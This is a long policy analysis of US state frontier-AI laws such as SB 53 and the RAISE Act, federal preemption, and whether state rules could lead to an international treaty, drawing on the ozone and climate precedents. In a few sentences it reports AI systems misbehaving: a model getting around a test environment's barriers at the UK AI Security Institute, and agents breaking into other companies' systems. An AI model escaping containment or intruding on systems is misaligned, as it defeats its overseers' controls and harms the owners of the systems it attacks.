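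Existing laws also exempt some government uses of AI. SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A treaty that copied these exemptions would restrict Anthropic but not an American intelligence agency that used Mythos against China.

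Foreign developers are also largely out of the states' reach. New York's law covers only models with some link to the state, and California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or money there. One developer the laws could miss is Moonshot, a Chinese company whose model Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August. The model has more than two trillion parameters, but its estimated training compute is below 10^26 operations, so SB 53 would probably not cover it even if Moonshot were based in San Francisco.

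### Whether a disclosure treaty would help

A treaty made only from the state laws would therefore be about disclosing frameworks, test results and incident reports. Supporters of this approach argue that governments need evidence before they can write good limits. Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that acting early could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They see laws like SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, and think other governments will want much of the same information, such as reports on models that cause serious harm within their borders.

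Governments would give up little under a treaty that requires disclosure, so they would have less reason to refuse it or cheat than they would with a cap on training. They would also have to settle practical questions that any stricter treaty would need answered, including what counts as an incident and which office receives the report.

Critics can answer that companies already disclose a good deal and remain poorly prepared. CSIS cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for risk management. In a 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and the legislature did not claim that transparency would be enough.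 Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" from a much stricter bill, but his warning fits a disclosure treaty better.

The danger is greatest when no reports arrive, because people may take the silence as proof of safety. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of a serious incident in a given year. If its government would report an incident 90% of the time, a year without a report leaves about a 9% chance that one happened. If the government would report only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 41%.

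Reporting may also be more reliable in some countries than in others. American journalists, courts and former employees often reveal what companies leave out. According to Colville, the Chinese developer Z.ai removed a public list of software flaws its model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A secretariat might receive many reports about American models and few about Chinese ones, even if both misbehaved equally often. Independent audits would do more to correct this than longer reporting forms.

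On balance, a disclosure treaty seems worth having as long as governments do not present it as control over frontier AI. It would improve on the present channel with little added burden, and the false assurance comes mainly from leaving out the checks. But it might become a substitute for limits. The record of environmental treaties is mixed. In 1985 governments agreed to share research on the ozone layer without promising any cuts, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. The 1992 climate convention required countries to report their emissions and review whether their promises were adequate, but they took five years to agree on the first binding cuts, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992.

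## Whether US state law has led to international law before

In June 1975 Oregon became the first American state to ban aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Twelve years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. California also limited greenhouse gases years before the federal government did, yet the United States has now left the Paris climate agreement twice.

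A state law is a useful precedent for a treaty only if it makes the treaty more likely than it would otherwise have been. This could happen in four ways:

- Other governments see that the rule works and copy it.
- Companies prefer a single rule, so they follow the strictest one everywhere or ask governments to bind their competitors too.
- Companies that face different rules in different states ask Congress for one federal law.
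- American negotiators can press other governments harder because their own country has already acted.

State law can influence law elsewhere through what political scientists call the California effect, a term David Vogel coined in the 1990s. If a government with a large, rich market sets a strict standard, companies that want to sell there may meet it in all their products, and then have little reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere.

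Most of the ways a state law could lead to a treaty involve the federal government, and this extra step weakens the effect. Suppose that a state law raises the chance of a federal law from 30% to 40%, and that a federal law raises the chance of a treaty from 5% to 15%. The state law then raises the chance of a treaty by only one percentage point, from 8% to 9%.

### Oregon and the aerosol ban

In the early 1970s manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and most spray cans. The main events between the first warning and the treaty were:

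| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| June 1975 | Oregon bans CFC aerosols, with effect from March 1977 |
| September 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences supports the theory |
| March 1977 | The UN holds the first international meeting on ozone depletion |
| March 1978 | Federal agencies ban most CFC aerosols |
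| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | The main American industry group supports international limits |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |

Oregon acted while the federal government hesitated. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC, voted three to two to reject a petition for a national ban. But a federal task force had already recommended banning most CFC propellants unless later research cleared them, according to *NASA and the Environment* (Lambright, 2005), a history of NASA's ozone research. The Ford administration and DuPont, the largest producer, wanted to wait for that research. When it came, the National Academy of Sciences advised the government to postpone regulation (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*).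 Two agencies nevertheless proposed a phase-out the following month. CPSC (1977) cited the Academy's findings when it announced the federal plan.

Fluorocarbon emissions from aerosols were also falling outside Oregon. American aerosols released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Oregon had about 1% of the country's population, so it probably accounted for about two million pounds of the 211-million-pound drop, and its ban applied for only the last ten months of the period.

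Consumers and companies did more. The household products company SC Johnson gave up CFCs in the month Oregon passed its law. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that bans in Oregon and two cities gained support when SC Johnson and others advertised against CFC products. They also report that almost every American company had switched to sprays without CFCs before the federal ban. They took part in the later work on ozone, so they are not neutral historians. Switching was easy because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less.

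Oregon's law may still have made a national rule look harder to avoid. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) show that legislators there were discussing a similar bill in April 1975, and a company that sold the same deodorant in all 50 states had reason to fear that each would set its own rule. But a federal task force already favoured a ban and the Academy supported the theory, so the federal ban would probably have come without Oregon.

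### From the federal ban to the Montreal Protocol

There is better evidence that the federal ban influenced the treaty. According to *The Green Spiral* (Kelsey, 2014), a study of how regulation changes what companies want, the ban reduced American demand for CFCs while European producers kept their aerosol market, so American companies wanted equal rules abroad. They also expected stricter American rules, and *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) argues that they preferred international limits to domestic ones that bound only them. In September 1986, just before the negotiations, their industry group endorsed international limits, ending its shared position with European producers.

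That was eight years after the federal ban, so the ban cannot be the whole explanation. The ozone hole had revived public concern in the meantime. Reducing CFCs was also worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). A government in that position needs much less persuading to sign a treaty than one that expects to lose from it.

The California effect was weak for CFCs. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States after the ban, as Andersen and colleagues note, but much of Europe kept using CFCs in its own sprays. Companies could evidently afford to make two versions. European governments accepted limits on CFCs only through negotiation.

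DuPont stopped looking for substitutes for the other uses of CFCs in about 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again only in 1986. DeSombre therefore rejects the common assumption that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had these substitutes. The British producer ICI identified a promising refrigerant in the mid-1970s and then shelved it. Many substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies would not build factories for them until the law guaranteed customers.

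The Montreal Protocol provided that guarantee, although it initially required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs over about ten years. By June 1990 DuPont had invested nearly $250 million in substitutes, and both it and ICI were building factories. Britain, which had opposed strong limits in 1987, now supported a complete phase-out, while France, whose main producer had invested little, still resisted. Governments agreed that month to end production by 2000. By 1992 all the main producers except Germany's had invested heavily, and several of them wanted faster limits to increase demand for their new products. Governments brought the date forward to 1996 that year.

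Kelsey calls this a "green spiral", in which a modest rule leads companies to invest, and the investment gives them a reason to support a stricter rule. Britain and France had the same scientific evidence and took different positions, which fits Kelsey's account better than the simpler explanation that the evidence became stronger. By comparison, farmers who used methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages ozone, had not been through earlier rounds of regulation, and in 1992 their opposition helped to limit the agreement on it to a freeze. Germany fits Kelsey's account less well, because its government turned against CFCs under pressure from environmentalists before its main producer had invested in anything else.

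Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty made it harder for producers to escape the limits by moving abroad. Many factories in developing countries also belonged to multinationals based in member countries or made goods for export to those countries. DeSombre thinks the problem was also unusually easy to solve because it involved a few specific man-made chemicals, and because the main producers were the companies best placed to sell the replacements.

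### California's car rules and carbon market

California limited pollution from car exhaust in the 1960s, before the federal government did. Congress then let the state keep stricter standards than the national ones, and later let other states adopt California's, so carmakers faced two sets of rules. *The Politics of Preemption* (Vogel, 2022) examines cars, energy-efficient appliances, chemical safety and labels on genetically modified food. In all four cases, companies first opposed the state rules, then accepted stronger federal ones to stop states from going further.

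California repeated the pattern with greenhouse gases. In 2002 it passed the first American law to limit greenhouse gas emissions from cars, and more than a dozen states followed. In 2009 carmakers accepted a national standard that closely matched California's. President Obama counted the federal car standards towards the emissions cut he promised before the Paris conference in 2015. State law therefore gave American negotiators something to offer, although the car standards were one measure among many and the agreement did not depend on them. The Trump administration has since begun to dismantle the federal limits, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Global Fallout From America's Climate Retreat*.

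In 2006 California also passed a law requiring the state to cut its total emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. Kelsey traces the law's political support to earlier state rules. California had 98.6% of the country's wind generating capacity in 1990, so it had an industry that stood to gain. The state had also stopped tying electricity companies' earnings to how much power they sold, which removed a reason for them to oppose saving energy. In 2010 opponents, funded largely by out-of-state oil companies, asked voters to suspend the law. The state's largest electricity companies and many technology investors defended it, and voters rejected the proposal.

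One result of the law was a carbon market, in which the state limits total emissions and companies trade emissions permits. California linked its market with Quebec's in January 2014, so a company in either place can use permits from both, and the link has survived a federal lawsuit. Of these cases, the link is the closest to a state making an international rule by itself. But few other governments have joined. Seven American states had planned a common market with Canadian provinces, and by the end of 2011 all but California had left the project. Ontario joined in January 2018 and withdrew later that year, after a change of government.

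The green spiral did not start at the global level. Kelsey argues that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with binding targets, was too weak to change what large industries wanted in the United States and China. Low-carbon companies grew in both countries, but so did fossil fuel companies. The supporters that California's laws had created in the state could not outvote coal and oil interests in the rest of the country.

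### Leaving Paris and staying in Kigali

When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed an alliance to pursue the agreement's goals. The three states could keep their own climate laws, but a US state can't be a party to the agreement, and the United States left in 2020 and again in January 2026.

Sun and Yitong (2025) argue in *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0* that American withdrawal cannot reverse the worldwide move away from fossil fuels, because so many other governments and organisations are involved. They may be right about emissions, but the same argument is weaker for a treaty on frontier AI, because so much of the computing capacity is in the United States and California could not become a party in the country's place.

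State law did more for the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases used as substitutes for CFCs. In 2017 a federal court blocked the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating HFCs under existing law. Between 2018 and 2020, 13 states passed their own HFC laws, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (Rabe, 2026). Congress passed a law in 2020 that prevented further state rules for five years, because it wanted to spare national companies from having to meet different requirements in different states. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

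This is the clearest link from state law to a treaty in either case, but the states helped the United States join an existing treaty rather than prompting its negotiation. American manufacturers also held patents on the next generation of chemicals and feared losing foreign markets if the country stayed out, so the states added to pressure that was already strong.

The result has lasted better than American membership of the Paris Agreement. In April 2026 Rabe found that Trump had not tried to leave Kigali and that nobody in Congress had formally tried to repeal the 2020 law, though Congress had stopped paying into the treaty's fund for poorer countries and the agency was planning to delay some rules. Kigali has the Senate's consent, a federal statute and continued industry support, whereas presidents joined and left the Paris Agreement without Congress.

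### What has happened with AI so far

Of the four ways, pressure for a federal law has the most evidence. According to CSIS, the drafters of a possible federal bill are drawing on core elements of the state laws. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) points out that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also includes incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic already want a single national law.

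AI companies have less need of a federal law than companies did with HFCs, though, because New York and Illinois followed SB 53 closely and legislators in Michigan and Utah have introduced similar bills. Phillips-Robins and Singer conclude that developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption predicted. A federal law could also be weaker than the state laws it replaced, since the Trump administration, unlike the companies in Vogel's four examples, wants to preempt state laws without setting stronger rules.

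Companies prefer to follow a single rule, which has helped the California model spread between states, but there is no clear case of the model spreading abroad. China's draft export rule has the same compute threshold as California's, but that figure came from a federal order.

The California effect could work for AI rules about how a developer trains or tests a model. Training a frontier model is too expensive for a developer to make a separate version for each market, so such a rule would affect users everywhere. A rule about release is easier to confine to one place, because a company can withhold the product there. Both kinds of rule depend on the developer caring about the market. The leading American companies have offices, staff and customers in California and can't easily leave, but a Chinese developer can do without California, much as European companies kept selling CFC sprays at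 home.

There is little evidence yet that the state rules work. Companies have shown that they can publish frameworks, as the leading ones already did, but nobody has shown that the frameworks make an accident less likely. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither California's law nor New York's specifies how officials should analyse the reports they receive. Officials in the 1970s could measure the fall in CFCs from aerosols within a few years, but no similar measure exists for the risk of losing control of a model.

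There is no evidence that state AI laws have strengthened the US negotiating position. By 1987 the United States had banned most CFC aerosols for nine years, so it could ask Europe to catch up. Today American negotiators work for a president who rejects global AI rules and whose administration has tried to override state ones. If they cited SB 53 to ask China for more openness, Chinese officials could reply that the federal government doesn't support the law.

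### Substitutes, soldiers and the price of a rule

Ozone is also a poor guide to AI because no company has a safe product that does everything a frontier model does. DuPont could lose its CFC business and still sell other refrigerants to the same customers. Specialised models can replace a frontier model only for some tasks, and a developer that stopped at a limit would give up the more capable models it hoped to sell. Auditors, testing companies and makers of tamper-resistant chips might gain from a treaty, but they are small compared with the companies that would lose. A law that required their products or services would help them grow.

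Military interests also favor keeping frontier AI, though they came to favor giving up CFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, armed forces came to see ozone depletion as a security threat and stopped requiring CFCs in their equipment. They had to find another way to cool or clean the same machines, whereas armed forces that gave up frontier AI would worry that their enemies had kept it.

The heads of American AI companies have nevertheless begun to ask for common limits. This looks something like the CFC industry's change of position in 1986, but the cause seems to be different. DuPont wanted its competitors to carry a burden that American law had already put on DuPont. The state AI laws had cost the AI companies almost nothing, and publishing a framework puts OpenAI at no real disadvantage to a Chinese rival. The companies' leaders spoke up after agents had broken into other companies'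 systems and as AI began to speed up its own development.

Newsom's proposal for state standards, compulsory outside testing and shutdown orders would burden developers more. If California enacted it, they would have a stronger reason to demand the same rules for their competitors abroad, but also a stronger reason to ask Congress to override California, which would be quicker than waiting for a treaty with China.

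## What the Constitution and Congress allow states to do

Congress could override California's AI laws with an ordinary statute, and a court could strike them down even if Congress doesn't act. Neither has yet done so to a state law on frontier AI. States face tighter limits in their dealings with other countries. California may regulate OpenAI, but it may not sign a treaty that commits it to doing so.

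### Treaties, compacts and foreign policy

Article I of the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. A state may make an "agreement or compact" with another state or a foreign power only if Congress consents. The Supreme Court reads this requirement more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover even two border towns agreeing to share a fire engine. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it held that states need consent only for agreements that increase their political power at the federal government's expense. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), a banking case, it identified some signs of a true compact: the parties create a joint body, make their promises conditional on each other's, or give up the right to change their own laws alone.

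A state can also intrude on foreign affairs without signing anything. Oregon once allowed people abroad to inherit from Oregonians only if their governments would let them keep the money and gave Americans the same inheritance rights. The federal government did not object to the rule, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) because Oregon's judges had in effect been passing judgment on communist governments.

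In later cases the Court looked for a conflict with actual federal policy. A 1996 Massachusetts law penalised companies bidding for state contracts if they did business in Burma. Congress passed milder sanctions three months later and let the president adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Court held unanimously that the state law interfered with the federal sanctions.

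*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for SB 53, because it also concerned a California disclosure law. The law required insurers doing business in the state to disclose the policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that the families of Holocaust victims could make claims. The president had signed agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlement. No agreement expressly displaced state law, but the Court held by five votes to four that California could not enforce its law.

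The Trump administration could try the same argument against SB 53, since the White House accord with six AI companies also relies on voluntary controls. But the accord is with American companies, while *Garamendi* was based on agreements with foreign governments. The incident channel with China is closer to those agreements, but it has no published text, and a company that reports an incident to California can still report it to Washington.

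### Rules that reach beyond a state's borders

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. AI laws are likely to be challenged on these grounds because a developer trains one model for the whole country. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law regulated conduct outside Colorado because it applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

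*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) had already weakened that argument. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce almost none of it, so nearly all the burden fell on farmers in other states. The Supreme Court let the law stand by five votes to four, and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls conduct in other states. Courts can still strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

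SB 53 should pass that test easily because it treats developers in California and elsewhere alike, and publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. The shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November carries more legal risk because an order to halt a model could cut off customers in all 50 states, although preventing an imminent catastrophe is also a much larger benefit than the humane treatment of pigs.

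### The ruling on California's link with Quebec

In October 2019 the first Trump administration sued to break the link between California's carbon market and Quebec's. William Shubb, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled for California twice in 2020.

In the case that led to Shubb's March ruling, the government argued that the link was effectively a treaty. Shubb held that the ban on state treaties covers weightier arrangements, such as military alliances and transfers of territory. He then checked the link for the signs of a compact from the 1985 case. The non-profit that helps to run the joint market has no power to regulate, and California and Quebec can each change their own rules or leave. The agreement asks a departing member to try to give 12 months' notice, but Ontario had left much faster.

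The July ruling dealt with the government's foreign policy argument, that the link undermined the president's plan to leave the Paris Agreement and seek a better deal. Shubb found no clear federal policy that the link contradicted. A hope of negotiating a better deal is much vaguer than the signed agreements in *Garamendi*. The government also had not shown that the link had more than an incidental effect on foreign relations.

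The government appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021. The rulings therefore come from only one trial judge, and another judge could disagree.

### An arrangement with Britain or the European Union

Suppose that California and Britain want to exchange reports of critical safety incidents. They could do it loosely or bind themselves:

| | Loose version | Binding version |
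|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-binding memorandum | Agreement with legal duties |
| California's promise | To share reports where its own law allows | To send every report within 24 hours |
| Condition | None | Britain must do the same |
| Joint body | None | A secretariat that decides what counts as an incident |
| Leaving | At any time | After 12 months' notice |
| Consent of Congress | Probably unnecessary | Probably necessary |

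The loose version requires less of California than the Quebec link does, so it would probably survive a challenge under the compact clause. The Legislature would first have to amend SB 53, which does not include foreign governments among the recipients of incident reports. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" might already include a British agency, though a court could decide that legislators meant only American ones.

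Foreign policy would be a smaller problem with Britain than with most countries, because the American and British governments agreed in 2024 to cooperate on testing AI models. The Justice Department could still object that a report might reveal unpatched flaws in American software. Federal export law might also restrict sharing some of the technical details.

An arrangement with the European Union would be riskier. A report from California could become evidence in a European Commission case against an American company, and an administration that rejects global AI rules could describe that as interference in its foreign policy. The administration could strengthen its argument by first signing its own agreement with the EU on a different way of handling incidents, which would make the dispute look much more like *Garamendi*. California could lower the risk by sending anonymised summaries, but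 these would be little help to an official trying to stop an ongoing attack.

### What a treaty would do to state law

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, so they can displace state law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty, even if it could not have passed them otherwise. Congress had limited the hunting of migratory birds in 1913, but lower courts had held that it had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri challenged the new law, and the Court upheld it.

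Congress hardly needs this extra power for AI, because frontier developers do business across state lines. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) matters more. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate, and required American courts to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state. It held that the treaties did not by themselves create law that American courts could apply, and that the president could not create such law with a memorandum. Texas executed José Medellín in August 2008, leaving the United States in breach of its obligations.

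An AI treaty in which governments promised to require incident reports would probably also need a statute from Congress before it bound companies. Until then, OpenAI would not have to report to anyone under the treaty, and California's law, SB 53, would stand. An executive agreement with China might not displace SB 53 either. *Garamendi* gives some support to a president who claims that it would, but in *Medellín* the Court treated such cases as a narrow group about settling financial claims against foreign countries. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want to see a statute from Congress as well as a signed agreement.

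Congress also cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, as the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997). Congress could ask or pay California's Office of Emergency Services to collect reports for a treaty secretariat, but the state could refuse.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first attempt at federal preemption would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" (original wording, quoted in Hung, 2026). In the Senate, Ted Cruz changed the ban so that states that enforced AI rules would lose federal funding, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). On 1 July senators voted 99 to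 1 to remove it from the bill. An attempt to add a ten-year ban to the annual defence bill also failed later that year, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed federal agencies to pressure states. It told the Justice Department to sue them and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered worst and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. Governors and members of Congress from both parties objected, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

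The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January. Its memo named three grounds for lawsuits, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise illegal. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force does not change what any company must do. The task force has to win in court first, and the second ground is weak for frontier AI as long as no federal regulation covers it.

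Agencies were slow to carry out the rest of the order. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but in May National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that it had stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

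### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). The most serious response was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft of 4 June by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have imposed federal duties on developers in exchange for preempting state laws. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). For three years, states could not have regulated how companies develop models, but could still have regulated how people use them.

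In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The sponsors split up the draft, and eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

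The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly their definition of catastrophic risk, but it is stricter in several respects:

- A developer counts as large if over three years it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would catch some heavily funded companies that fall below the states' $500 million revenue test.
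- Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.
- Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that concealed an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

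In return, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. California might argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new, since they were in force before the bill. But the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as targets. The preemption section has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

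The clause would leave more to the states than the moratorium would have. States could still enforce general laws, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, could probably continue. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The clause also does not mention state shutdown orders or limits on training, but a court might still find that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal one.

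Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, as Lau and colleagues noted on 1 December.

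Whether a state law is "more protective" may be hard to judge. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline could be shorter than the federal one, while its definition of an incident covers fewer events. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, or keep New York's deadline and apply the federal definition. Congress would do better to specify in the bill which approach courts should take.

| Federal effort | Position in early December 2026 |
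|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Executive order and task force | In operation, but no state AI law struck down |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act | Split into separate bills, none of them enacted |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act with floor preemption | Summary only; no full text |

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both houses and could pass federal minimum standards more easily than a limit on how strict state laws can be, but Trump could veto those standards. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes, about 30 more than the Democrats will have.

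### What the courts have decided

No court has yet decided whether SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois law is valid. The closest cases are three lawsuits that xAI brought against other state AI laws.

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law in April. Both sides then agreed to delay enforcement, as Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) explains, and in May the state replaced the law before any judge had ruled on it. The department itself objected that the law required discrimination, so even a ruling would not have been a test of preemption alone.

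The Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September, a judge refused to block the ban. The main reasons were xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling is weak evidence about the ban's merits. xAI has appealed.

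The third case could affect the frontier laws directly. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI says this violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. A trial judge refused in March to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). On 18 November an appeals panel seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

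Much depends on how strictly the appeals court reviews such laws, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three standards it could apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would endanger almost any compulsory disclosure, including the safety frameworks in SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. The trial judge applied a middle standard, and California wants the most lenient one. A broad win for xAI would restrict Congress as much as the states, because the First Amendment also applies to federal laws such as the FRONTIER Act. A treaty would not avoid this restriction, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights.

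### Federal standards in place of state ones

California and New York let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and audits, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In all three states, officials can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as equivalent. A developer violates state law if it declares that it will follow the federal standard but then doesn't.

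The clauses refer to federal standards, so a foreign or international rule would not qualify by itself. But a statute implementing a treaty would be federal law, so the states could designate it without amending their own laws. If the treaty required reports within 72 hours and defined incidents at least as broadly as the states do, one report could satisfy California, New York and Illinois. If the deadline were five days, California could still accept the report, but New York and Illinois probably could not.

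The clauses could also help with an agreement that Congress never approved. Suppose a president agreed with China on a standard for incident reports, and the Commerce Department published it as guidance. The guidance would not be legally binding, but if California designated it and OpenAI chose to follow it, California could penalise OpenAI for failing to comply. This enforcement would be modest, since a company could decline and follow the state rule instead, but it would not require the Senate's approval.

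Morrison Foerster's lawyers point out that the clauses also make a court less likely to find that the state laws conflict with a future federal statute that does not mention preemption. The clauses would not protect the state laws from an express preemption clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single rule cite the number of state bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI.

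The total also covers subjects from deepfakes to hiring software, and the three frontier laws are a small part of any patchwork. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, gave a better example of conflicting duties: some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they could use to do it. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that 50 different laws could make America fall behind China.

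A stronger reason for a national rule on catastrophic risk is that the harm would not stay in one state. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal rule would also cover developers with few ties to California or New York, and federal officials can use classified intelligence that state officials may never see.

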